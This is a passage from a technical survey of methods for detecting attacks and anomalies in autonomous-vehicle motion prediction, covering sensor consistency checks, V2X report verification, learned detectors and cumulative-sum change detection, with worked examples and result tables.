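The variance rule did better than the support vector machine in tests on three-second Apolloscape trajectories. At the setting the team chose, it had a detection rate of 88% and a false alarm rate of 27%. Accuracy was similar for attacks on all three predictors, which is plausible because the rule uses only the motion.

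A detection rate of 88% is good for a rule with one threshold, but the rule also flags more than a quarter of benign trajectories. Zhang and colleagues attribute these false alarms to normal driving that has the same unsteady pattern. They smoothed flagged trajectories before prediction, which does less harm than braking if the alarm is false. The false alarm rate is too high for any response that disturbs traffic.

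Lowering the threshold to catch gentler attacks would make this worse. At two positions per second, the smooth sway has an acceleration variance of about 0.3 m²/s⁴, while 5 centimetres of measurement noise alone produces 0.24. The rule works because the attack search tended to produce jerky motion, but a forecast can be wrong without it.

### Agreement between sensors and between frames

Consistency checks can catch some falsified tracks that move smoothly, because they do not rely on the shape of the motion. The designer has to decide how much disagreement to allow. Suppose camera positions have errors of 0.3 metres (one standard deviation) and radar positions have errors of 0.4 metres. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and a threshold of three standard deviations is 1.5 metres. An attacker could then move the camera's estimate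 by half a metre and seldom raise an alarm.

Averaging the difference over nine frames would lower the threshold to 0.5 metres if the errors were also independent from frame to frame. However, sensor errors often persist across frames. For example, a badly calibrated camera shifts every position slightly to one side, and averaging does not remove this shift.

Some systems check whether an object moves like the kind of object it is labelled as, instead of comparing positions. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, a defence against attacks that make the vehicle's perception software misclassify objects. A neural network estimates the object's class from its track, and the system raises an alarm if this differs from the class the detection model assigned. The check also uses the autonomous vehicle's own speed to make evasion harder. The paper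 reports a detection rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 5%, even for attackers who know about the defence. PercepGuard would not help against an attacker who drives an ordinary car, since the software labels it a car and it moves like one.

*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) compares successive camera frames. The system finds distinctive points in the image, such as corners, and estimates their 3D positions from earlier frames. It then uses the vehicle's estimated motion to calculate where those points should appear in the next frame. If they appear elsewhere, either the estimated motion or the estimated position of an object is wrong. For a phantom obstacle, the system assigns the image points inside the obstacle's box the distance given by the perception software. Those points actually belong to something further away, such as a kerb, so they do not appear where the system predicts.

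Xu and colleagues tested PhyScout with Apollo 7.0 in the CARLA driving simulator. In one test, they falsified the vehicle's own position, increasing the offset by 0.2 metres in each frame. The matching error rose to 132, above the alarm threshold of 40. They report that the system detected every attack they tried, with a delay of less than 100 milliseconds, and did not need a graphics processor.

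The tests cannot show how the alarm thresholds would perform on other attacks, because the team chose the thresholds by running normal and attacked scenarios and picking values that separated them. In the simulator, the team altered data inside the driving software without attacking the sensors themselves, and they acknowledge that physical attacks might change the image points differently. The attack goals they list include making obstacles appear, vanish or change class, but not shifting a real car's box by half a metre, which is the kind of error that LiDAR and camera attacks on prediction rely on.

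An attacker can also corrupt a track by disturbing the timing of sensor data. Perception software often combines each camera image with the LiDAR scan closest to it in time. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker inside the vehicle's network who causes the software to pair images with the wrong scans. Delaying the LiDAR data by one frame reduced average precision in detecting cars by up to 88.5%, and delaying the camera images by three frames reduced car-tracking accuracy by 73%. Each image and scan is genuine, so inspecting them separately would not reveal the attack.

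The same team's defence is AION, which Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, describe. A neural network turns each camera image and each LiDAR scan into a list of 256 numbers. The team trained it so that an image and a scan from the same moment produce similar lists, and so that similarity falls as the time between them grows. For three recent images and three scans, AION calculates the similarity $S_{ij}$ of every pair. It then finds the path $P$ through this table, moving forwards in time, that has the highest total similarity:

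$$\phi = \max_{P} \sum_{(i,j)\in P} S_{ij}.$$

If the sensors are synchronised, the best path pairs each image with the scan from the same moment, and the total is close to 3. Mismatched data lower the total, which raises the anomaly score.

The team simulated seven kinds of timing attack on two driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. When only one sensor was affected, the average ROC AUC was about 0.95. When both were affected, it depended heavily on the attack:

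| Attack on both sensors | KITTI | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Same constant delay | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Reversed order | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Five other kinds | 0.87–0.93 | 0.91–0.94 |

The paper's summary gives an average of 0.92 for attacks on both sensors, but this leaves out the two worst kinds. With all seven included, the average is 0.75. An ROC AUC of 0.10 is far worse than chance and means that attacked data usually look more normal than benign data. This happens because an old image matches an equally old scan, so the data from the two sensors are perfectly consistent even though the scene has already changed. Reversing the scores would not help, because a stationary vehicle on a quiet street produces the same pattern. Shahriar and colleagues suggest adding a source that the attacker has not delayed, such as the vehicle's motion sensors.

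AION is fast enough for a vehicle, adding about 3.3 milliseconds to a cycle of 50 to 100 milliseconds. Its greater limitation for motion prediction is that it is designed only to detect timing attacks. Cardboard placed beside a parked car corrupts the LiDAR data without changing when the data arrive, and an attack carried out by driving a real car leaves both the timing and the data intact.

Consistency checks may also suit end-to-end driving systems, which may have no separate history trajectory to examine. In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues look for disagreements between cameras and over time. Their attacks in CARLA include electromagnetic interference, artificial ghost objects and image blur caused by sound waves, and the worst reduced a system's driving score by up to 99%. They claim better detection than existing methods, but only for attacks that corrupt the images.

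### Checking radio reports

Detectors can also check radio messages from other vehicles. The European standards body ETSI (2023) describes tests for detectors that examine the speed, position and acceleration in Cooperative Awareness Messages. Such detectors can catch crude attacks. In the satellite-spoofing tests by Jiménez and colleagues, the reported speed changed without the acceleration and braking phases of a real car, and the accelerations exceeded what standard vehicles can achieve. A simple limit on acceleration would have exposed these messages, but it would not have detected the false vehicle once its speed was steady.

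The next table applies three checks to the false reports that *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* takes from the VeReMi dataset. The entries follow from the definitions, and the last column assumes the receiver's sensors have a clear view.

| False report | Limits on calculated motion | Reported speed against change in position | Receiver's own sensors |
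|---|---|---|---|
| Same position every time | Missed, looks parked | Caught if the reported speed is true and the car is moving | Caught once the car has moved away |
| Constant offset | Missed | Missed | Caught if the offset exceeds the tolerance |
| New random position each time | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| New random speed each time | Missed, positions are true | Caught | Caught if the sensors measure speed |
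| Correct values sent late | Missed | Missed | Caught if the car has moved further than the tolerance |

The constant offset and the late report pass both checks that use only the messages, so the receiver needs independent evidence. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) obtains it from the radio signal. The receiver drops a report if the sender claims to be beyond radio range, or if the claimed distance $d_{\text{decl}}$ differs too much from a distance $\hat d$ estimated from the received signal:

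$$|d_{\text{decl}} - \hat d| > \tau_p\, \hat d.$$

The tolerance $\tau_p$ is a fraction of the distance. With a tolerance of 20%, a sender estimated to be 100 metres away could misstate its distance by up to 20 metres and still pass. At that tolerance, about 5% of honest reports would fail if the signal-based estimate had an error of 10%. The paper also considered penalising senders whose reports failed the check, but noise then lowered the trust scores of honest vehicles, so the final scheme only drops the report. Because the check measures distance but not direction, a false position at the same distance from the receiver would pass. The check also cannot verify forwarded messages, because the receiver has no signal from the original sender.

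Cameras, radar and LiDAR locate a vehicle much more precisely. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) proposes a software agent that compares each reported position with the receiver's LiDAR and radar data. If the sensors find no vehicle there, the agent passes the case on for further analysis. This first step must finish in less than 10 milliseconds, so it can only be a light check.

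Errors in honest reports limit how strict such a comparison can be. *Robust Fusion of Object-Level V2X for Learned 3D Object Detection* (2026) notes that satellite positioning has time-varying errors of around a metre and that transmission delays add to them. For a car moving at 20 m/s, a position that arrives 100 milliseconds late is off by 2 metres unless the receiver corrects for the delay. *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (2026) found that satellite-positioning error alone can produce ghost vehicles when software combines radio reports with sensor data. One scenario with noisy reports had four ghost objects on average. A detector that flagged every mismatch would often flag honest senders, while one that tolerated several metres of error would miss a false shift large enough to put a car in the next lane.

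Collective Perception Messages, which list the objects a sender has detected, allow vehicles to check one another. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Antonopoulos, Bolovinou and colleagues, 2026) describes three such checks. A reported object should lie within the sender's field of view. Vehicles with overlapping views should agree on which parts of the shared area are occupied. And if a vehicle claims to be where others can see it, they should detect it. Contradicting several vehicles counts more heavily against a sender than contradicting one. The paper's 90 evaluations varied the positioning error and the number of cooperating vehicles, but not whether the reports were honest, so they provide no detection rate for these checks.

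Radio reports are especially useful for a car hidden behind a building or a lorry, but the receiver's own sensors cannot verify them there, so checks of this kind matter most in such cases. When sensors are blocked, the agent in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* passes on every message that contains a position, which is cautious but produces more false alarms. Other vehicles may have a better view, but their reports help only if enough of them are nearby and honest. If two attackers reported the same false object and one honest vehicle reported an empty road, the majority rule would count against the honest vehicle.

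## Detectors that learn from driving data

Physical-limit checks and consistency checks both miss an attack carried out by driving smoothly, because the motion is possible and the readings from every sensor match. A learned detector compares the trajectory with examples of driving. Supervised detectors train on examples that include labelled attacks, while unsupervised detectors train only on ordinary driving and flag whatever differs from it.

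Jiao and colleagues presented one detector of each kind at the robotics conference IROS 2023. They tested both on trajectories that an automated search had optimised to mislead a predictor. Researchers have mostly tested other learned detectors on bad driving or distribution shift, so much of the direct evidence about attacks comes from this study.

### Features borrowed from a predictor

A two-second history in Argoverse has 20 positions, or 40 coordinates. These coordinates alone are not enough to determine whether the car is in a bend or behind a slow lorry. To add this context, Jiao and colleagues reused part of a predictor trained on normal driving. A one-dimensional convolutional network applies the same small filters along each history trajectory, so it can respond to brief braking whenever it occurs. A graph neural network then treats lanes and road users as connected points and passes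 information between them.

The team froze this feature extractor, keeping its parameters fixed while training the detectors. It turns each scene into 128 numbers, which both detectors start from. This design could save computing time on a vehicle whose own predictor already calculates such features. But an attacker who can disturb a predictor may also be able to disturb the features that the detector relies on.

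The tests used lateral attacks, designed to cause sideways error, and "random" attacks, designed to cause error in any direction. The search optimises both, so "random" refers only to the direction of the error.

### Training with labelled attacks

The supervised detector uses contrastive learning, which trains a network by comparing pairs of examples. An encoder compresses the 128 features into a code of 32 numbers. Each training batch contains $N$ normal scenes and $M$ attacked ones. The encoder learns to give normal scenes similar codes and to give attacked scenes codes unlike those of normal scenes. For two normal scenes with codes $s_i$ and $s_j$, and attacked scenes with codes $a_1, \ldots, a_M$, the loss is

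$$\mathcal{L}_{ij} = -\log \frac{\exp(s_i^{\top} s_j/\kappa)}{\exp(s_i^{\top} s_j/\kappa) + \sum_{m=1}^{M}\exp(s_i^{\top} a_m/\kappa)}.$$

The product $s_i^{\top} s_j$ measures the similarity between two codes. For codes of length 1, it ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The constant $\kappa$ controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Training minimises the average loss over all $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs of normal scenes.

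Suppose $\kappa$ is 0.5, the two normal scenes have a similarity of 0.8, and the batch contains two attacked scenes. If both attacked scenes also have a similarity of 0.8 to the first normal scene, the fraction is 1/3 and the loss is 1.10. If training lowers their similarity to −0.8, the fraction rises to 0.92 and the loss falls to 0.08.

The loss has no term for the similarity between two attacked scenes, so the encoder may place them far apart as long as both are far from normal driving. This makes sense for a detector, since attacks need not resemble one another. However, the encoder learns the separation only from the attacks in its training data, and it does less well on attack patterns missing from that data.

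Once the encoder is trained, a support vector machine learns the boundary between normal and attacked codes. The team notes that a simpler detector could measure distance from the average normal code, but they chose the support vector machine so they could compare different codes using the same classifier.

### Training on normal driving alone

Labelled attacks are hard to obtain because nobody knows in advance what attackers will do. The unsupervised detector avoids this problem by learning to compress and rebuild normal trajectories. Its encoder compresses the 128 features into ten numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the trajectory from them. The detector raises an alarm when the rebuilt trajectory differs greatly from the original.

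Jiao and colleagues gave parts of the code a fixed meaning:

| Part of the code | Numbers | Meaning | Assumed distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral intention | 3 | Going straight, moving left or moving right | Categorical |
| Longitudinal aggressiveness | 1 | Time headway | Log-normal |
| Remainder | 6 | Other information needed to rebuild the trajectory | Gaussian |

Time headway is the time between two successive vehicles passing the same point. A car travelling at 15 m/s, 30 metres behind another, has a headway of 2 seconds. Moving left or right includes turns and lane changes.

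The labels for intention and headway come from the normal trajectories themselves, so nobody has to annotate an attack. A semantic loss penalises the encoder when its values $z$ differ from these labels $g$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{3} g_i \log z_i + (g_h - z_h)^2.$$

The sum covers the three intentions, and $h$ is the headway. If a car turns left, the first term is 0.11 when the encoder gives "left" a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 when it gives "left" a probability of 0.1. An error of half a second in the headway adds 0.25.

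Training also pushes each part of the code towards its assumed distribution. For each part, a separate network, called a discriminator, learns to distinguish the encoder's values from samples of that distribution, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. The model is called an adversarial autoencoder because these networks are trained against each other, not because of any attack on the vehicle.

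The reconstruction loss compares the input $y$ with the rebuilt version $\hat y$. A difference smaller than 1 contributes half its square, and a larger difference contributes its size minus 0.5. For example, a difference of 0.2 contributes 0.02, and a difference of 3 contributes 2.5. A few badly recorded positions therefore affect training less than they would if every difference were squared.

The method relies on the short code being unable to store the details of an attack. If a car wobbles in a way that matches no ordinary manoeuvre, the decoder should return a smoother trajectory, and the reconstruction error should be large. However, the decoder could accurately rebuild an attack that resembles the start of an ordinary lane change, so the detector would miss it.

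### Results on familiar attacks

The next table gives the ROC AUC and then the PR AUC for each of the two datasets. The supervised methods were trained and tested on the same attack pattern. The one-class methods are included for comparison.

| Method | Argoverse 1, random | Argoverse 1, lateral | Argoverse 2, random | Argoverse 2, lateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Supervised** | | | | |
| Support vector machine on accelerations | 0.63 / 0.43 | 0.75 / 0.51 | 0.59 / 0.31 | 0.64 / 0.40 |
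| Support vector machine on the ten-number code | 0.85 / 0.74 | 0.96 / 0.92 | 0.84 / 0.65 | 0.95 / 0.89 |
| Support vector machine on the contrastive code | 0.93 / 0.86 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.94 / 0.87 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| **Unsupervised** | | | | |
| One-class support vector machine on trajectories | 0.58 / 0.36 | 0.64 / 0.30 | 0.55 / 0.28 | 0.54 / 0.26 |
| One-class support vector machine on TS2Vec features | 0.54 / 0.30 | 0.56 / 0.29 | 0.54 / 0.30 | 0.57 / 0.27 |
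| Reconstruction from the ten-number code | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.83 / 0.56 | 0.77 / 0.47 | 0.79 / 0.48 |

TS2Vec is a general method that uses contrastive learning to learn features of time series without labels. Its ROC AUC stays close to the 0.5 of random guessing, so its PR AUC of 0.27 to 0.30 suggests that roughly a quarter of the test trajectories were attacks.

The contrastive detector scored highest in every column. For random attacks on Argoverse 1, its ROC AUC was 0.93, compared with 0.63 for the detector that used only accelerations. The reconstruction detector reached 0.81 without training on any attack, close to the supervised version of the same code. Labelled examples helped more with lateral attacks, where the reconstruction detector scored 0.83 and the supervised version scored 0.96.

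The acceleration baseline's low scores are weak evidence against simple detectors in general. The baseline is modelled on the support vector machine of Zhang and colleagues, who found in their own tests that a threshold on the variance of acceleration did better. Jiao and colleagues did not include that threshold. In addition, Argoverse records ten positions per second, and at that rate a few centimetres of position noise can produce acceleration errors larger than the real accelerations.

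Another test compared different codes for random attacks, using a support vector machine each time. Its results show where the improvement over accelerations came from. Jiao and colleagues report the F1 score, which combines the precision $P$ and the detection rate $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

At a fixed detection rate of 0.8, F1 on Argoverse 1 was 0.51 for accelerations, 0.66 for the predictor's 128 raw features and 0.81 for the contrastive code. About half of the gain thus came from the predictor's features and the rest from contrastive training. The ten-number code scored 0.68 both with and without its semantic labels, so the labels did not help detect a familiar attack, although they did help with an unfamiliar one.

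This comparison relies on F1 because the ROC AUC reported for the raw features, 0.61, looks wrong. The ten-number code has a similar F1 and a PR AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.68 for the raw features, but its ROC AUC is much higher, at 0.85.

One of the main results is certainly wrong. The March 2023 preprint gives the contrastive detector an F1 of 0.99 for lateral attacks on Argoverse 2. With the detection rate fixed at 0.8, even perfect precision gives

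$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.8}{1 + 0.8} \approx 0.89.$$

Either the figure is a mistake or the team calculated it at a different detection rate. The ROC AUC for the same test is 0.98, as it is on Argoverse 1, so the finding that lateral attacks are easier to detect does not depend on this figure.

A detector with a good ROC AUC can still raise many false alarms. For random attacks on Argoverse 1, the reconstruction detector has an F1 of 0.65, which corresponds to a precision of 0.55. Nearly half of its alarms would be false, even though attacks are far more common in the test set than they are likely to be on a road.

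### Boundaries, densities and reconstruction

Most unsupervised detectors draw a boundary around normal driving, estimate how common a trajectory is, or try to reconstruct it.

A one-class support vector machine transforms the training examples with a kernel and fits a boundary in the transformed space. The boundary separates most examples from the origin by the widest possible margin. The designer chooses roughly what share of the training examples may fall on the wrong side, often 1% or 10%. A new trajectory's anomaly score is its distance beyond the boundary.

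Deep support vector data description (DSVDD) replaces the surface with a sphere. A neural network learns to place the codes of normal trajectories close to a fixed centre $c$, and the anomaly score is the distance from it:

$$\alpha = \lVert z - c \rVert.$$

In the version Wiederer and colleagues tested in their 2022 benchmark, the network also has to reconstruct the trajectory. This makes it less likely to give every input the same code, which would be an easy way to make all the distances zero.

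A density model estimates the probability of a trajectory under normal driving. Kernel density estimation does this by adding up the contributions of all the training examples, with nearer ones counting for more:

$$\hat p(z) \propto \sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z-z_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

The bandwidth $h$ determines how near an example must be to contribute much to the estimate. An example at distance $h$ contributes 0.61, while one at distance $3h$ contributes 0.01. If $h$ is too small, even normal trajectories appear isolated. If it is too large, the estimate is so smooth that an attack near normal driving gets almost the same density as normal driving.

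The density calculation takes longer as the training set grows, because the detector compares each new trajectory with every stored example. In the 2021 study by Wiederer and colleagues, one calculation took 0.07 milliseconds with 1,000 examples and 112 milliseconds with a million. The team estimated that a system running 20 times a second would be limited to fewer than 700,000 examples. Accuracy fell only slightly when they kept a smaller random sample, so this limit need not prevent the detector's use in a vehicle.

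A normalizing flow avoids storing the examples. It is a neural network that converts a trajectory $x$ into a code $z$ through steps that it can reverse exactly. Training makes the codes of normal trajectories follow a Gaussian distribution, whose density is easy to calculate. The density of the trajectory itself then follows from

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(z) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|.$$

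The last term corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around $x$. *Bounding-Box Trajectories Matter for Video Anomaly Detection*, a 2026 paper on surveillance video, uses a flow to score how objects move. Each step of the flow splits the features in half. One half stays unchanged and determines how the network shifts and scales the other, and the halves swap roles at the next step. This design keeps every step reversible and makes the correction term quick to calculate.

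Reconstruction detectors can be much simpler than the one Jiao and colleagues built. A constant-velocity model calculates speed and direction from the first two positions and continues the trajectory in a straight line at that speed. Linear interpolation draws a line between the first and last positions and spaces the intermediate points evenly. In both cases, the anomaly score is the distance between the actual positions and the corresponding points on the line, so turning and hard braking both raise it.

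Neural networks can reconstruct more complicated movements. *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* (2025) describes DiffTAD, which reconstructs vehicle trajectories using a diffusion model, a model that learns to recover normal data from noisy versions. DiffTAD also takes the movement of other vehicles into account.

All of these detectors depend on anomalies being harder to reconstruct than normal driving. An ordinary reconstruction loss doesn't guarantee this, because training never compares the two. A powerful network may reconstruct an attack accurately, or produce a large error on a complicated but normal manoeuvre.

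*A Joint Reconstruction-Triplet Loss Autoencoder Approach Towards Unseen Attack Detection* (2025) identifies the lack of enforced separation as a weakness of detectors for connected vehicles and addresses it with a triplet loss, which compares an example with one that should be similar and one that should be different. The paper uses data from vehicle networks, not history trajectories, but the triplet loss resembles the contrastive training of Jiao and colleagues.

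### Tests on abnormal driving

Wiederer and colleagues compared these methods on their two datasets of bad driving. MAAD (2021) contains simulated highway driving, and R-U-MAAD (2022) has 160 annotated test sequences in replayed city traffic. For R-U-MAAD, the detectors learned from about 206,000 real Argoverse sequences.

The table compares their ROC AUC and their false alarm rate at a detection rate of 95%. Both measures apply to individual time steps. The graph autoencoder accounts for surrounding vehicles, and the lane-graph autoencoder also uses a map.

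| Method | MAAD | R-U-MAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.83 / 75% | 0.72 / 81% |
| Linear interpolation | 0.75 / 95% | 0.73 / 82% |
| Single-vehicle autoencoder | 0.56 / 85% | 0.77 / 78% |
| Graph autoencoder | 0.82 / 67% | 0.77 / 76% |
| Lane-graph autoencoder | Not tested | 0.75 / 76% |
| Graph autoencoder with one-class support vector machine | 0.86 / 50% | 0.59 / 91% |
| Graph autoencoder with kernel density | 0.86 / 50% | Not tested |
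| Graph autoencoder with DSVDD | Not tested | 0.70 / 85% |

On MAAD, the density model had the highest ROC AUC, at 0.863. The one-class support vector machine reached 0.860, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs. A constant-velocity line was about three points behind. Many of the staged anomalies involved sudden braking or swerving, which a straight line fits poorly.

Results varied by type of bad driving. The density model had a ROC AUC of 0.997 for skidding and 0.98 for leaving the road, but only 0.73 for driving the wrong way. The graph autoencoder uses changes in position, and the team suggests that adding absolute positions could help detect wrong-way drivers. When one car obstructed another by braking hard, the constant-velocity model scored 0.98 and the density model 0.82.

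The team also added passive cars to 22 of the test sequences. As the number of cars rose from two to four, the ROC AUC of the density model fell only from 0.92 to 0.89. For one version of the graph autoencoder that used reconstruction error, it rose from 0.69 with two cars to 0.78 with three, then fell to 0.52 with four. The model had been trained on two cars, so the extra traffic was a distribution shift.

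The ranking reversed on R-U-MAAD. Reconstruction did best, and the one-class support vector machine fell to 0.59 with the graph autoencoder and 0.50 with the single-vehicle one, even though the team gave the support vector machine a slight advantage by choosing its settings with a fifth of the annotated test data. Success on two simulated cars was therefore a poor predictor of success in city traffic. The benchmark compared 11 methods but did not include the density model that had led on MAAD.

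The best R-U-MAAD results were a ROC AUC of 0.77 and a PR AUC of 0.60, which is three times the chance level because about 20% of the labelled time steps are abnormal. But detectors set to catch 95% of the abnormal time steps also flagged at least 76% of the normal ones.

Adding information about other cars and the map brought almost no benefit. The single-vehicle autoencoder scored 0.766, the graph autoencoder 0.768 and the lane-graph autoencoder 0.753, although many of the anomalies can be recognized only in context. A car in the wrong lane, for example, may move normally. One plausible reason context helped so little is that a network can rebuild a car's trajectory from that trajectory alone, so training does little to make it use the map. Jiao and colleagues took their features from a network trained to forecast, and a forecast depends much more on the road ahead. Wiederer and colleagues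 similarly conclude that detectors need new loss functions to learn useful features from context.

R-U-MAAD has one advantage over the attack tests of Jiao and colleagues, in which a detector may respond to traces of the alteration. People drove the same simulated target car with the same keyboard controls in both the normal and the abnormal test sequences, so a detector cannot tell the two groups apart just by recognising simulated motion.

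### A score based on gradients

De Vita and colleagues look for unfamiliar input in a neural network's gradients, which may reveal it even when the network's errors do not. A gradient measures how much the loss would change if a value inside the network changed slightly. Calculating one normally requires the correct answer, but the vehicle does not know the road user's future path when it makes its forecast. The team therefore has the network predict the second half of the observed history from the first half, because the second half is already known.

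Their method keeps the encoder of an existing predictor frozen and trains a new decoder for this task. On Shifts, a dataset with 25 past positions over five seconds, the decoder sees the first 12 and predicts the other 13. The software stretches both halves by interpolation to the lengths that the original predictor expects. The decoder returns a mixture of Gaussian distributions, which allows for several possible continuations. The loss is

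$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{past}} = -\log p\big(X_{\text{past},2} \mid X_{\text{past},1}, c\big),$$

where $X_{\text{past},1}$ and $X_{\text{past},2}$ are the two halves and $c$ is the surrounding scene. The anomaly score is the length of the gradient with respect to $h_L$, the values entering the decoder's last layer:

$$S = \lVert \nabla_{h_L} \mathcal{L}_{\text{past}} \rVert_2.$$

A simplified case with one position and one Gaussian shows that predictions with similar losses can have very different gradients. If the prediction has standard deviation $\sigma$ and misses by $e$, the loss is $e^2/2\sigma^2 + \log\sigma$, ignoring a constant, and the gradient with respect to the predicted position has size $e/\sigma^2$. A prediction with $\sigma = 1$ metre that misses by 1 metre has a loss of 0.5 and a gradient of 1. A more confident prediction with $\sigma = 0.2$ metres that misses by 0.41 metres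 has about the same loss but a gradient of about 10. Its gradient is larger because the predicted standard deviation is small and the true position is about two standard deviations away.

On the unfamiliar cities and weather in Shifts, the ROC AUC was 0.710, compared with 0.568 for the best earlier method, a density model that fits a mixture of Gaussians to the predictor's internal features. Using the plain loss as the score gave 0.51, and using an autoencoder's reconstruction error gave 0.50. A version that took the gradient over all the network's parameters reached only 0.59.

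The near-chance result for reconstruction is understandable in this setting, because a car driving steadily through an unfamiliar city is no harder to reconstruct than one in a familiar city. An attack alters the trajectory itself, so it can still affect reconstruction error, as Jiao and colleagues' result of 0.81 shows.

For the movements left out of the Argoverse training data, the ROC AUC was 0.71 for right turns, 0.70 for left turns and 0.79 for fast trajectories. The best comparison methods scored 0.61, 0.55 and 0.71. These results are less reliable than those on Shifts because they varied more between runs and the unfamiliar trajectories often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones.

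This reversal is a practical problem because a detector that raises an alarm for large gradients would tend to miss inputs with unusually small ones, and a designer would need labelled examples to know that the direction had changed. The team suspects that removing so much of the training data prevented the network from training properly. If so, a predictor trained on complete data might avoid the problem, but the experiment cannot confirm that.

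The method did best at warning of collisions in the driving simulator. At intersections, its ROC AUC was 0.96, compared with 0.68 for the best alternative, an isolation forest. An isolation forest divides the data at random and scores an example as unusual if a few divisions separate it from the rest. The gap was smaller at roundabouts, at 0.96 against 0.91, and in merging traffic an ordinary autoencoder matched the new method at 0.999. The anomaly score took 3 to 4 milliseconds to calculate, fast enough for a system that updates ten times a second.

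These experiments test whether the method detects distribution shift and driving failures, not attacks. It might detect an attack that sharply changes the newest positions, because the first half of the history would then predict the second half poorly. But a smooth attack could keep the second half predictable from the first and produce only a small gradient.

### Few newer tests on attacks

Researchers have rarely tested learned detectors from 2025 and 2026 on trajectories optimised to mislead a predictor. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) describe work on effective countermeasures as limited. Their defence is designed to make forecasts more robust and does not flag suspicious trajectories.

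Other recent detectors address related problems. Lyu and colleagues use the errors of a Transformer predictor to find unusual highway scenes, but their data contain no labelled attacks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* trains and tests a detector on false radio reports, which are attacks but were not optimised against a motion predictor. *CP-Guard+* (2025) looks for malicious vehicles among those that share perception data, so its input also differs from a history trajectory.

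*Detecting subtle cyberattacks on adaptive cruise control vehicles* (2023) gives some evidence that learned detectors can find subtle attacks on vehicle motion. It simulates traffic in which some cars have compromised cruise control that alters how they follow the vehicle ahead. Its detector is a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces artificial examples of normal traffic and another learns to distinguish them from the training data. The paper reports that the detector found all three types of stealthy attack and outperformed other common neural networks. However, car-following equations generated both the normal and the abnormal traffic. Real drivers vary more than these equations, so the detector could be less able to separate attacks from normal driving on a road.

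## Detectors that watch prediction errors over time

A vehicle can monitor its predictor's errors over time instead of scoring a single history trajectory. A few seconds after each forecast, it has seen where the other car went and can calculate the error. One large error is weak evidence of a change, because predictors often misjudge ordinary drivers. If the errors stay high over many forecasts, something has probably changed, such as the weather, the type of road or the way the other car is driving.

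Spotting a change in prediction errors quickly is an example of what statisticians call "quickest change detection". *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys the methods for this task, some of which come from factory quality control. These detectors use one number per forecast, its error, so they work with any predictor.

### Measuring delay and false alarms

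Let $e_t$ be the prediction error at step $t$. Errors follow a distribution $f_0$ before an unknown step $\nu$, called the change point, and a different distribution $f_1$ from $\nu$ onwards. The detector raises its alarm at step $N$, and the alarm is false if $N < \nu$.

The usual measure of false alarms is the mean time to false alarm, which is the average number of steps before an alarm when nothing ever changes:

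$$\text{MTFA} = \mathbb{E}_\infty[N].$$

The usual measure of speed is the worst-case average detection delay:

$$\text{WADD} = \sup_{\nu \ge 1}\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}\ \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[(N-\nu)^+ \mid e_1,\ldots,e_{\nu-1}\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\nu$ is the average when the change happens at step $\nu$, and $(\cdot)^+$ replaces negative values with zero. The formula takes the least favourable change point and the least favourable errors before it. Those earlier errors affect the delay because a few large ones just before the change can leave the detector close to an alarm. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that he chose a worst case because, for a given mean time to false alarm, no rule has the shortest average delay for every change point.

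### The cumulative-sum rule

The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, keeps a running score of the evidence for a change:

$$W_t = \max\left(0,\; W_{t-1} + \log\frac{f_1(e_t)}{f_0(e_t)}\right), \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

The score $W_t$ rises when an error is more likely under $f_1$ than under $f_0$ and falls when it is less likely. The score cannot drop below zero, so a long period of good forecasts does not delay a later alarm. The detector raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $b$.

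As an example, take Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1 metre, whose mean rises from 1 metre to 2 metres. (Real displacement errors cannot be negative, so this is a simplification.) The logarithm then becomes

$$\frac{(e_t-1)^2-(e_t-2)^2}{2} = e_t - 1.5.$$

Each step therefore adds the error minus 1.5:

| Error (m) | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the score | −0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
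| Score | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

Before the change, the average step is −0.5, so the score stays near zero. After the change, the score rises by 0.5 per step on average. This average rise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(f_1 \Vert f_0)$, which measures how easily data can distinguish the two distributions.

Xie and colleagues give the threshold and the approximate delay for a required mean time to false alarm of $1/\alpha$ steps:

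$$b = |\log\alpha|, \qquad \text{WADD} \approx \frac{|\log\alpha|}{D(f_1 \Vert f_0)}.$$

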